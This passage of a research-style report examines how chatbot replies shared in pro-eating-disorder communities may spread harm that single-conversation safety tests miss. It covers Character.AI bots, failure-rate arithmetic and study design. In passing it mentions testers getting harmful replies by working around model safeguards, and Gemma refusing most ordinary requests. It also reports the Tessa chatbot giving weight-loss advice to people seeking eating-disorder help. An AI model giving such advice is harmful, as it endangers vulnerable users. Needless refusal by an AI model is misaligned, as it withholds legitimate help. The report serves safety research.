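*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) gives a better idea of how widely people use shared chatbots. Between July 2024 and January 2025, Lee and Joseph collected 3,023,955 bots. They started with creators on the site's front page, then moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and so on, taking up to five bots from each creator.

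The median bot had 373 chats, and the most popular had 457 million. About 48,000 bots, 1.6% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions.

Lee and Joseph then analysed 2.1 million of the bots' opening messages. At least a quarter of the bots drew on existing fiction or real celebrities, and romance, school life and emotional support were common themes. In one group of bots, a character catches the user self-harming and comforts them. The researchers focused on fandoms, storylines and the balance of power between user and character, so they did not measure how common pro-eating-disorder bots were. They also note that they studied how people create bots, not how they use them.

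Graphika's examples of eating-disorder bots included some with over 3,000, 5,000 and 15,000 chats, or roughly 8, 13 and 40 times Lee and Joseph's median of 373. Popular bots had far more. These comparisons are rough, because Graphika may have picked its busiest examples and one person can start many chats. Lee and Joseph's method also favours popular creators, so the true median may be lower. Even so, a bot could seriously harm a few thousand vulnerable users and barely affect statistics for the whole site.

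According to Lee and Joseph, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes that several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. These allegations concern individual users and don't show that harm spread through groups.

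The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s will not transfer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million accounts and that state regulators are pushing back. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

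Futurism, Graphika, and Lee and Joseph all gathered their data before the ban on open-ended chat for minors, so their findings may not describe the site today. Some makers of pro-eating-disorder bots may have left for other platforms. A new owner could also change or delete every bot at once, but this would not affect the screenshots people have already posted elsewhere.

### How often people share chatbot output

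These sources show that people share chatbot output in eating-disorder communities, but they don't show how often this happens or that it has made anyone ill.

To calculate how often people share output, researchers would need both the number of outputs people post and the number models produce. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and Graphika collected examples of posts but had no access to developers' logs. Lee and Joseph counted chats with bots, but not the screenshots or links people posted afterwards. A developer knows how many replies its model gives but can't see most of the copies people post. The recent *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* covers reposting of social media posts, not chatbot replies.

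There is even less evidence about illness. None of these researchers followed the health of people who saw the shared material, or compared them with similar people who didn't see it. The estimates of peer influence from Finnish classrooms can't substitute for that evidence, because the pupils' experiences didn't involve chatbots.

### How sharing could make a practice seem normal

Four mechanisms could make a model's output more harmful in a group than in the original conversation. The evidence for each combines observation and inference.

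One is selection. A user can ask a chatbot the same thing several times and post only the result she likes best, which in a pro-eating-disorder community may be the most extreme. Suppose that a chatbot's meal plans vary in strictness from 1 to 10, with every level equally likely. The average plan scores 5.5. If each member asks for five plans and posts only the strictest, the plans that the group sees will average about 8.8. The model has not changed, and a tester who sampled its replies at random would still get an average of 5.5. (The numbers are invented.)

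The Center observed members choosing results to post and encouraging others to do so, but it did not compare the posts with what members had left out, so it is an inference that they favour the most extreme results. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) gives this inference some support. The eating disorder specialists its researchers consulted said that patients who see the disorder as part of their identity may avoid treatment and look for AI support that does not challenge their beliefs. Such patients would have reason to discard a cautious reply.

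Groups do not always reward extremes. Graphika found that members disagreed about whether it was acceptable to encourage each other with insults about weight. In the Reddit study by Feldhege and colleagues, the members who wanted to weigh the least tended to raise their desired weights.

Reposting can also remove warnings, because a user can copy a harmful reply and leave out the warning that came with it. Of the 54 harmful text replies that the Center obtained in its 2023 test, 94% included a warning that the contents might be dangerous and advice to seek medical help. The Center got most of these replies by working around the models' safeguards, so they are not typical of what ordinary users saw. Only three of the 19 harmful image results carried a warning.

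The Center observed warnings in the original replies but did not check whether forum posts had kept them, so their loss in reposting is an inference. The loss would also depend on what people share. A screenshot can leave the warning out of the picture, while someone who runs a shared prompt may get a new warning with the reply. A custom chatbot can display a notice in every chat, and Character.AI told Futurism that it did so to remind users that the character was not a real person.

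It isn't clear how much protection people lose when a warning disappears. "Eating disorders don't really listen to rationality," Perumal told the BBC about being told that an image is AI-generated. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* that researchers tested how over 300 women reacted to Instagram pictures of real influencers and similar AI-generated ones. The AI-generated pictures may have harmed body image to a similar degree. A warning might still help someone who is not yet ill and came across the plan while looking for ordinary diet advice.

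Readers might give a chatbot's advice more weight because it seems neutral. They know that a forum member has her own reasons for recommending a strict meal plan, but may assume that a chatbot has none. Experiments on other kinds of advice make this plausible. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. However, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than a human forecaster. Neither paper tested meal plans or people with eating disorders.

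Nobody has shown that members of eating-disorder forums trust a plan more because a chatbot wrote it, so applying this mechanism to them is almost entirely an inference. People do seek out chatbots that play experts. One called "Psychologist" was among the ten most popular characters that Lee and Joseph found, with 197 million chats. Futurism also found bots that claimed expertise in eating disorders and then gave diet advice. But many of the bots that Graphika describes don't sound neutral. They imitate a sympathetic friend or a bully, so their influence may be more like that of another forum member.

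Finally, repeated posts can make a practice look common. People judge what is normal partly by what they see others do, and they can be badly wrong. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Prentice and Miller found that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards this imagined norm, but the women's did not. The finding may therefore not apply to pro-eating-disorder communities, since most of their known members are girls and women.

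A newcomer to an eating-disorder forum has even less information than those students, because she sees only what members post. If 20 people post about "the plan" and 500 others read the posts and ignore them, she sees only the 20 people following it.

One contact may be enough to pass on news, but people often adopt a new behaviour only after several contacts have done so, a pattern sociologists call complex contagion. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola randomly assigned 1,528 people to online networks in which each person had a few anonymous "health buddies". When someone joined a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. Some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's buddies tended to be linked to each other, so the same person often got messages from several of them. In the others, the links were random. About 54% of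 people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones.

In their Twitter studies, Lerman, Chu and their co-authors found that members of eating-disorder communities also interact mostly within tight clusters, which would give a newcomer the repeated contacts that complex contagion requires. If eating behaviour spreads this way, R is not enough to predict whether people change their behaviour, because ten posts from ten members could have more effect than ten posts from one. But Centola's result may not carry over to how people eat, since he studied people joining a health forum, which is easy and harmless.

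The Center saw repeated posting in its forum thread. No one has measured whether such posts changed what members thought was common, so this is an inference. Chatbots could strengthen the effect by making posts quick to produce, so that a few active members can fill a thread. They may also give different people similar answers to similar questions, which a reader could mistake for independent agreement. Phillippa Diedrichs, a psychologist at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that image generators tend to default to a narrow standard of beauty unless the user asks for something else. If 40 members each post an image of the same kind of body, a newcomer may think that 40 people chose it, even though it was largely the software's default.

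## Why a model can pass its tests while group harm grows

Tests of how chatbots answer people with eating disorders have found many unsafe replies from small models and few from the leading commercial ones. A low failure rate is good for the person asking, but it doesn't show how much harm reaches a group, and a model that fails less often can still do more harm overall.

### What current tests find

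*Food Noise & False Safety* covers versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three small models from 2024 that anyone can download. The researchers built 11,712 prompts, each with a context (what users reveal about themselves) and a request. Either part could be neutral or risky. A neutral prompt might come from someone who wants to eat well and asks what to have today. In a risky one, the user might mention an eating disorder or ask for a very restrictive meal plan.

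A clinician who specialises in eating disorders, one of the paper's authors, reviewed 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% safe. The headline figures are that up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts, but both come from very small groups of replies. For neutral prompts, the clinician marked 7 of Llama's 23 replies as unsafe, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%. Gemma did about as badly, but only one of Qwen's 23 replies was unsafe.

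The 68.2% probably overstates the problem. It matches 15 of the 22 sampled replies that Qwen gave when both the context and the request were risky. None of those 22 was an outright refusal, but an automatic check of all Qwen's replies to such prompts classed about 70% as refusals. The clinician rated every refusal in the sample as safe, so most of Qwen's replies to these prompts were safe unless the automatic check was badly wrong.

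Refusing is not always the best answer either. When the context was risky but the request was ordinary, Gemma refused 94% of the time and Qwen 46%. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted replies that balanced safety with empathy.

Leading models seem to do far better, although their developers use different prompts and graders. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages on single messages that carried some risk of reinforcing disordered eating. With no added instructions, the model replied harmlessly to 95.69% of them through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach it. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, standing instructions raised this to 99.43%. In both settings the model answered all the harmless questions about nutrition, recovery and body image without refusing any. Anthropic's staff also reviewed longer conversations about disordered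 eating, but published no failure rate for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a November upgrade, so these figures are for the previous version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. The gains for eating disorders were among the largest. OpenAI built these tests from some of its hardest real cases and warns that the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

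Any failure rate also depends on what the testers count as a failure. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of AI for people with eating disorders. They sorted the answers into seven categories:

- general health advice that is wrong for someone who is ill
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
- help with hiding symptoms
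- creation of thinspiration
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders and what they look like

Many tests cover only part of this list. Winecoff and Klyman note that the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, treated eating disorders as a form of intentional self-harm and explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. Both are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. A model could have passed no matter how much dieting advice it gave. Many other classification schemes also put eating disorders under self-harm, so readers can't tell from the results how a model handles eating disorders specifically.

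The interviews show what experts worry about but don't measure how often it happens. Winecoff and Klyman found their experts through personal networks and recommendations, and two had worked at Graphika, so the list is not fully independent of Graphika's findings on chatbots. All seven categories concern what a model does with the person using it.

Coverage is incomplete for other risks besides eating disorders. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks their builders had defined in advance. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they left out.

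### Rare failures at scale

Suppose that ten million conversations about food with a model produce 1,000 harmful replies, a rate of 1 in 10,000. If users post 1% of these replies, ten go up in groups. Suppose also that each post gets 500 views and that the sharing ratio, R, is 0.5. The ten posts lead to five more, which lead to an average of 2.5 more, and so on:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 posts

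At 500 views each, that is 10,000 views. If R is 0.9 instead, the same ten posts lead to a total of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 posts and 50,000 views. (All these numbers are invented.) The general formula is:

views = conversations × failure rate × share posted × views per post / (1 − R)

A single-conversation test estimates only the failure rate. If testers took 20,000 prompts from the same conversations, they would expect two failures whether R was 0.5 or 0.9, because R depends on what people do after the model replies. The last row of the table shows a model that fails half as often but whose users belong to the group that shares more.

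| Failure rate | R | Expected failures in 20,000 prompts | Posts | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 50 | 25,000 |

The model in the last row is twice as safe on the test as the model in the first row, but its harmful replies get two and a half times as many views.

The test is also too small to measure such rare failures well. A model that fails on one in 10,000 prompts has about a 14% chance of passing all 20,000. Even if a model passes every prompt, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 20,000. At that rate, ten million conversations would contain 1,500 harmful replies.

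The formula simplifies a good deal. R is an average, so with only ten starting posts, one might spread widely while the rest barely spread. R could also be higher for more extreme replies. Views are an imperfect measure of harm, since the same few hundred members may account for most of them, and many of those members will scroll past.

Published failure rates can't be used directly in the formula, because testers choose difficult prompts. Fable 5.1 failed 0.57% of Anthropic's disordered-eating prompts on claude.ai. In ten million conversations about food, that rate would mean 570 failures if 1 in 100 conversations resembled the test prompts, 5,700 if 1 in 10 did, and 57,000 only if all of them did. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of correction and show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use, depending on how common the risky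 situations are.

### Selection by a group

A test that samples replies at random estimates how often one attempt goes wrong. In a group, it is often enough for one member's attempt to go wrong, because that member can post the result for everyone. Suppose that 100 members each ask once for something that a model provides 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them gets it is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

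With 300 attempts the chance is 95%. The model still behaves well 99% of the time, and a test would report exactly that.

Lowering the failure rate helps, but a bigger group can cancel the improvement. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 members who each try once have just under a 10% chance of at least one success, but with 1,000 members the chance is back to 63%. The forum that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined had over 500,000 users. If 1% of them tried once, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give them about a 39% chance of at least one success.

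The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is only partly realistic. A model might always fail on some wordings and never on others. Then 100 members who sent the same words would all succeed or all fail, so the group's chance of success would be no better than one person's. But the group would need to find a working wording only once, because every member could then copy it.

Some tests already account for repeated attempts. When OpenAI measures how well GPT-6 Astra resists automated attackers over several turns, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time, which gives a much better idea of what a group could obtain.

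These tests are designed around a determined attacker, though. Members of a forum may each ask one ordinary question and post the answers they like, so no one's conversation looks like an attack. If 100 members did this, a developer monitoring for accounts that repeat a request would see only that each member had asked once.

### An audience other than the person who asked

Testers judge whether a reply suits the person who asked for it. Once that person posts it, it reaches other people, who may be much more vulnerable. *Safe for Whom?* suggests how much this matters. Evaluators rated health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point safety scale. Advice for highly vulnerable users scored 5 ("safe") when evaluators knew nothing about the user, but identical replies scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when evaluators knew the user's circumstances.

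Telling the chatbot more about the user did not close the gap, whether the researchers added details that people said they would disclose or details that professionals considered relevant to safety. The gap is probably harder to close for a post in a group, since even a perfect description of the woman in the diet example would give the model no information about the girl who joined a month later.

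Protections for teenagers have the same limitation. OpenAI applies stricter rules on eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The woman who asked for the plan is an adult, so she correctly gets the answer meant for adults. The sixteen-year-old then reads it in the group, and the age check doesn't protect her because it applied only to the woman who asked.

A reply can help the person who asked and harm someone else. Anthropic's reviewers found that when users described restrictive eating, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate figures about their diet, mostly to persuade them to eat more. If a user posts only the figure in a group, without the argument for eating more, other members may try to compete with it. Nobody has documented this happening with Fable 5.1, but Anthropic describes such numbers as potentially harmful benchmarks when it discusses users who binge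 or purge.

Tessa, a chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association, is an example of ordinary advice reaching the wrong audience. According to Winecoff and Klyman, Tessa gave a limited set of prewritten replies until its technology provider replaced them with a generative model without telling the association. Tessa then started giving weight-loss advice to people who had come for help with an eating disorder. The association shut it down in 2023 after complaints on social media. The same advice would have been unremarkable in a general diet app, and the first MLCommons benchmark would not have counted it as a failure. Ordinary advice can also reach much the same audience without any change to the software, when someone posts a diet plan in a pro-eating-disorder community.

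The clinician's ratings in *Food Noise & False Safety* also depend on the imagined reader. When someone asks what to eat today, a typical tester sees a sensible answer, but a specialist who imagines a patient reading it may notice talk of control or of "good" and "bad" foods. That may be why a substantial share of the replies to neutral requests failed. This doesn't mean chatbots should answer everyone as if they were patients, because most people who ask what to eat are not ill.

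### Acceptable replies that add up

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that replies can do harm together even if each is acceptable on its own. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps confirming them, until other explanations become harder for the person to consider.

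Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They attribute it to safety work that concentrates on catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This is true even when the sample contains whole conversations, if testers score only the final answer.

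They also suggest why a chatbot might influence people more quickly than a social media feed, which mostly chooses among existing posts. A chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection and, if its memory is on, carry what it learned into the next session.

Li and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis in a position paper, and their evidence comes mainly from social media. In one study they cite, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later and adapted to the norms of their networks. Li and colleagues accept that repeated use can also change people for the better, and mention studies in which AI companions temporarily made users feel less lonely. They also acknowledge that a user who grows more isolated may have turned to a chatbot because they were already lonely.

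The paper concentrates on people and institutions that use AI repeatedly. But in a group, replies could also add up for someone who has never used a chatbot. Suppose 40 members each ask a chatbot one question about dieting, get an acceptable answer and post it to the group. A newcomer who reads all 40 answers in an evening sees 40 times as much as any asker got from the model. Even a study that followed all the askers for a year might find no effect, because each of them received only one reply.

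### Similar replies to many people

The testers' average also does not measure how similar the replies are. If a model gives 40 people 40 different acceptable meal plans, its failure rate is the same as if it gives them all one acceptable plan. But people who all received the same plan could mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

Similarity also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 100 members take advice from 100 unrelated sources, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. On average one member gets bad advice, and the other 99 can point out that it looks odd. If all 100 instead use a model that gives everyone the same answer, with a 1% chance that the answer is wrong, the average is still one. But now there is a 1% chance that all 100 get bad advice at once, and then no member has better advice to compare it with.

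There is some evidence that models repeat themselves in this area. *Food Noise & False Safety* reports that the models it tested suggested a very restricted set of foods, most of them typical of American diet culture. The paper lists this as a limitation, partly because the study did not vary the users' cultural backgrounds, and it did not measure how similar the replies were. The models were also small, and similar prompts would produce similar answers anyway, so the observation may not carry over to larger models and more varied users.

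The paper's main measure, "food noise", is less useful here. Clinicians use the term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. The researchers counted words they associated with such thoughts and found them in nearly all replies that gave advice. But their word list included common foods and cooking methods, so almost any recipe would count as food noise.

Giving many people the same suggestion can be good. If 100 unwell people ask for a diet and all get the suggestion to talk to a doctor, a newcomer may start to think of seeing a doctor as normal. Testers who scored replies one at a time would not count that benefit either.

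### What better tests would add

Tests with longer conversations reveal failures that single-message tests miss. On questions about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single messages through the API, but Anthropic judged only 60% of longer conversations appropriate throughout, compared with 94% on claude.ai. Part of the drop occurs because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If each reply independently had a 99.30% chance of being harmless, twenty replies would all be harmless 87% of the time. The rest of the drop is presumably due to a different scoring guide and harder scenarios, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm. Huang and colleagues also found higher failure rates in longer conversations, although the models ranked in much the same order.

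Another improvement is to measure rare failures more accurately. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model that answers billions of queries a day will sometimes produce even very unlikely replies. Finding these by brute force takes a great many samples. Their method uses importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They make an unsafe version of the model, collect replies from it, and weight each harmful one by how likely the real model would be to give it:

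p ≈ (1/n) × Σ h(y) × P(y) / Q(y)

Here p is the chance that the real model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt, n is the number of sampled replies, and h(y) is 1 if reply y is harmful and 0 if not. P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the real model and the unsafe version give that reply. Suppose 250 of 500 sampled replies are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each harmful reply. The estimate of p is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

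Angell and colleagues report that the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This would help with the selection problem, because anyone who knows p for a prompt can calculate the chance that a group of a given size gets a harmful reply. But the method applies to one prompt at a time. A developer would also need to know how often people send each prompt to predict the total number of harmful replies, and how often people share the results to predict views.

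Tests of accumulated effects would have to last longer than one conversation. Li and colleagues want researchers to specify a harmful outcome, follow users over repeated sessions, and look at differences between users as well as the average. Current benchmarks mostly don't do this. Huang and colleagues, for instance, wrote rules about long-term interaction for their design code but left them out of *EUDAIMONIA*, which measures only what a judge can see in a single response.

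Each of these methods could reveal something about the woman who asked for a meal plan. Longer conversations might show that the chatbot's advice got stricter, better estimates might show how often it failed to suggest seeing a doctor, and a study over several months might show that she became ill. But none of them tracks what happens when the plan reaches the group, and estimating its effects on people like the sixteen-year-old requires data on them as well.

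### Whose job is it?

A developer might reply that the tests are not at fault, since engineers who test whether a kitchen knife breaks do not predict how many people will cut themselves. Output tests are repeatable checks, made before release, of something developers control. They also help groups directly, because in the formula halving the failure rate halves the views if nothing else changes. Yu and colleagues warn, however, that a test score may not track real harm that closely. Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues accept that output checks and studies over time establish different things and that neither can replace the other.

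The developer could add that platforms have far more control over spread. A platform decides how to rank posts, which groups to recommend and what to remove. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total from 100 posts to 50, as much as halving the model's failure rate would.

This is a good argument against blaming a model's developer for everything that happens in a forum, but it leaves some problems unsolved. With custom chatbots, the developer and the platform may be the same company, as they largely were at Character.AI. In other cases, neither has enough information. The developer can't see most of what people post, and a forum's moderators can't tell whether a recent model update made such posts more common.

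Moderators who review posts one by one have the same problem as the testers, because they would find nothing to remove in forty meal plans that are each acceptable. Stricter rules can also harm people. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which heavy moderation removed posts that people in recovery relied on for support and made some of them feel erased.

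## Stating the harm, the comparison and the group to be studied

Before anyone can measure harm to a group, they have to decide exactly what they are measuring. One way is to write a single question that names the outcome, the population, the exposure, the comparison and the period:

Among [population], how does [exposure], compared with [comparison], change [outcome] over [period]?

The question "Does the chatbot make eating disorders worse in online communities?" is too vague, because two teams could answer it honestly and disagree. One might report that posts became harsher after the chatbot's release, and the other that diagnoses stayed the same.

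A better version is "Among everyone who belonged to a set of online dieting and body-image groups on 1 March, how does giving a random 30% of each group's members access to version 2 of the chatbot, compared with giving nobody access, change the average score on an eating-disorder symptom questionnaire over six months?"

Fixing the membership on 1 March keeps people in the study after they leave the group, which matters because those who stay may be the least well. But it leaves out newcomers, such as the sixteen-year-old in the diet example. A team studying newcomers needs a second question and has to allow for the chance that the chatbot changes who joins.

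The exposure is access to the chatbot rather than use of it, because researchers can assign access at random but people decide how much to use it. Li and colleagues describe a four-week study in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

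Drug trials require the same precision. In its guidance, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, calls the exact effect that a trial sets out to measure the "estimand". It asks researchers to plan for events such as patients stopping a treatment or taking a different one. Similarly, members of an online group might stop using the chatbot or switch to a competitor's, or the platform might ban the whole group.

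### Choosing an outcome

Each of the outcomes in the table misses something, and some take much longer than others to change. The times are rough.

| Outcome | What it misses | How soon it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom questionnaires | People who don't answer, or who hide their symptoms | Weeks |
| Perceived norms | Whether anyone acts on what they believe | Days to weeks |
| Help-seeking | People who want help but can't get it | Weeks to months |
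| Diagnoses | Everyone who is ill but has not seen a doctor | Months to years |
| Language in posts | People who only read, and people who have left | Hours to days |

Symptom questionnaires come closest to measuring illness in people who have never seen a doctor. *Collective Voice* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) cites average scores on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire of about 4.0 among people with a diagnosed eating disorder and 0.9 in the general population. Figures like these help readers judge whether a change in score is large. Other scales are harder to interpret. The Weight Concerns Scale runs from 0 to 100 but has no agreed threshold for a meaningful change, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

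To measure perceived norms, researchers can ask members what share of the group they think follows a strict diet, and ask each member privately whether they follow one themselves. If members guess 60% but only 20% say privately that they do, the group overestimates how common strict dieting is. This is the most direct test of normalization, but a member may come to think that strict dieting is common and still not diet.

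A study can miss an effect if it measures only one of several related outcomes. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used a prevention chatbot or went on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more among the chatbot's users, but the two groups did not differ in how much they came to accept thinness as an ideal.

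The length of the study also matters. In *Randomized trial of a digital single session intervention for body image*, 218 LGBTQ+ adolescents completed either a short online body-image programme or a similar programme modelled on supportive therapy. Body satisfaction improved more with the first programme immediately afterwards, but the difference was gone three months later. Harm might fade just as quickly, so a study that ended after one day could lead researchers to overestimate it.

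Help-seeking, like diagnoses among the Finnish pupils, can rise without more people being ill, so it is easiest to interpret alongside a symptom score. *Effects of chatbot components to facilitate mental health service* describes a trial in which help-seeking was the main outcome and a rise counted as success. All 205 participants had screened positive for an eating disorder and none was in treatment, so more help-seeking would almost certainly be good.

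Counts of diagnoses leave out most cases of eating disorders. Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, according to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% seek specialised treatment, often after 10 to 15 years. Suppose 1,000 people are ill and 200 of them have a diagnosis. If a chatbot persuaded another 50 to see a doctor and they were diagnosed, the number of diagnoses would rise by 25% even though the chatbot had made no one ill.

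Rates in health records can also change quickly for other reasons. *Teacher‐Led Universal Eating Disorder Prevention Programmes in Schools* notes that hospital admissions of teenagers with eating disorders in the UK rose by 59% after the first lockdown in 2020. If a company had released a chatbot that spring, anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the chatbot for the rise.

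Posts are the quickest outcome to collect but the least direct measure of health. They are useful as an early warning, but software that rates their harmfulness makes mistakes, and a group's posts can become more extreme just because its healthier members leave.

A team can measure all five outcomes, but it should name one as the main outcome before it sees the data. If a model had no effect and each of five independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A symptom questionnaire is usually the best choice for the main outcome, and the other outcomes help explain how any change came about.

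### Compared with what?

Suppose that in a community of 1,000 people, 20 would develop an eating disorder over a year if no AI were available. With last year's model the number would be 26, with the current model 23, and with a version of the current model that gave safer replies about food, 22. (These figures are invented.) The current model therefore causes three cases compared with no AI, prevents three compared with last year's model, and causes one compared with the safer version.

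All three answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to keep chatbots away from minors needs the comparison with no AI. A developer about to replace one model with another needs the comparison with the earlier model, and an engineer testing whether a particular safeguard works needs the comparison with the safer reply.

An earlier model is the easiest baseline for a developer to use, and the one that makes a new model look best if the earlier one was harmful. A company could truthfully report that every release was no worse than the last while the harm remained. It should therefore, at least occasionally, compare its models with no AI or with a source of advice that people already use.

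Some trials of mental health chatbots include more than one comparison. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. This let them test whether the therapy chatbot was better than nothing and whether it was better than a chatbot anyone could already use.

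Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a chatbot with prewritten replies for people awaiting eating-disorder treatment. The control group read online information on the same topics. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group, which suggests that the chatbot had an effect beyond that of the information it gave. If the control group had received nothing, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the information.

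### What members would have found anyway

Substitution occurs when people who lose one source of material turn to another, or when a new source replaces an old one. Pro-eating-disorder communities shared harmful diets and images long before chatbots existed, so a member who copies a strict plan from a chatbot might otherwise have copied one from another member.

Suppose 100 members follow a plan from a chatbot, and 80 of them would have followed an equally strict plan from the forum if the chatbot had refused. The chatbot then causes 20 extra people to follow such a plan. A safeguard that blocked all these replies would prevent the same 20 cases, so substitution reduces both the harm the chatbot causes and the good a safeguard can do.

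Substitution can also favour the chatbot. If someone who would have asked the forum gets a sensible answer from a chatbot instead, the chatbot has done some good, even if a nutritionist would have given a better one. One woman told Choi and colleagues that seeing so many people relapse in online communities had made her afraid she would never recover, but a chatbot that presented itself as having recovered gave her hope.

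The same study suggests how a safeguard could send people back to a forum. The chatbot had instructions not to share details that might trigger users. One participant said explicit accounts in online communities had helped her feel less alone, and she would have talked to the chatbot more often if it had been more concrete. Researchers who looked only at the chatbot's logs would see a safe conversation that ended early, and would not know whether she then went to a forum.

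A randomized study can account for substitution without tracking every alternative if people in the comparison group remain free to use whatever they normally would. The study then measures the effect of adding this chatbot to everything else available. Developers usually need to know this effect because they can't remove the alternatives. But if many people in the comparison group use a competitor's chatbot, the study may find almost no difference even when both products do harm. Researchers should therefore record which other sources people use and avoid calling such a comparison "no AI".

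### Direct, spillover and overall effects

Most methods for estimating causal effects assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This assumption fails for vaccines, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. It also fails for chatbot output that people share. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) defines several effects for studies in which people influence others in their own group but not people in other groups.

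The question about dieting groups can serve as an example. Suppose that the average symptom score is 2.0 in communities where nobody has access to the chatbot. In the treated communities, a random 30% of members have access and all of them use it. After six months, users there score 2.2 on average and non-users 2.1. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. (The figures are invented.)

| Effect | Who is compared | Result |
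|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in treated communities | 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1 |
| Spillover | Non-users in treated communities and members of untreated ones | 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 |
| Overall | All members of treated communities and all members of untreated ones | 2.13 − 2.0 = 0.13 |

Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover effect "indirect". They also define a total effect, which compares users in treated communities with people in untreated ones. Here it is 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2, the sum of the direct and spillover effects.

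The overall effect is an average across the whole community. Users are 30% of members and score 0.2 higher than they would have without the chatbot, while the other 70% score 0.1 higher:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13

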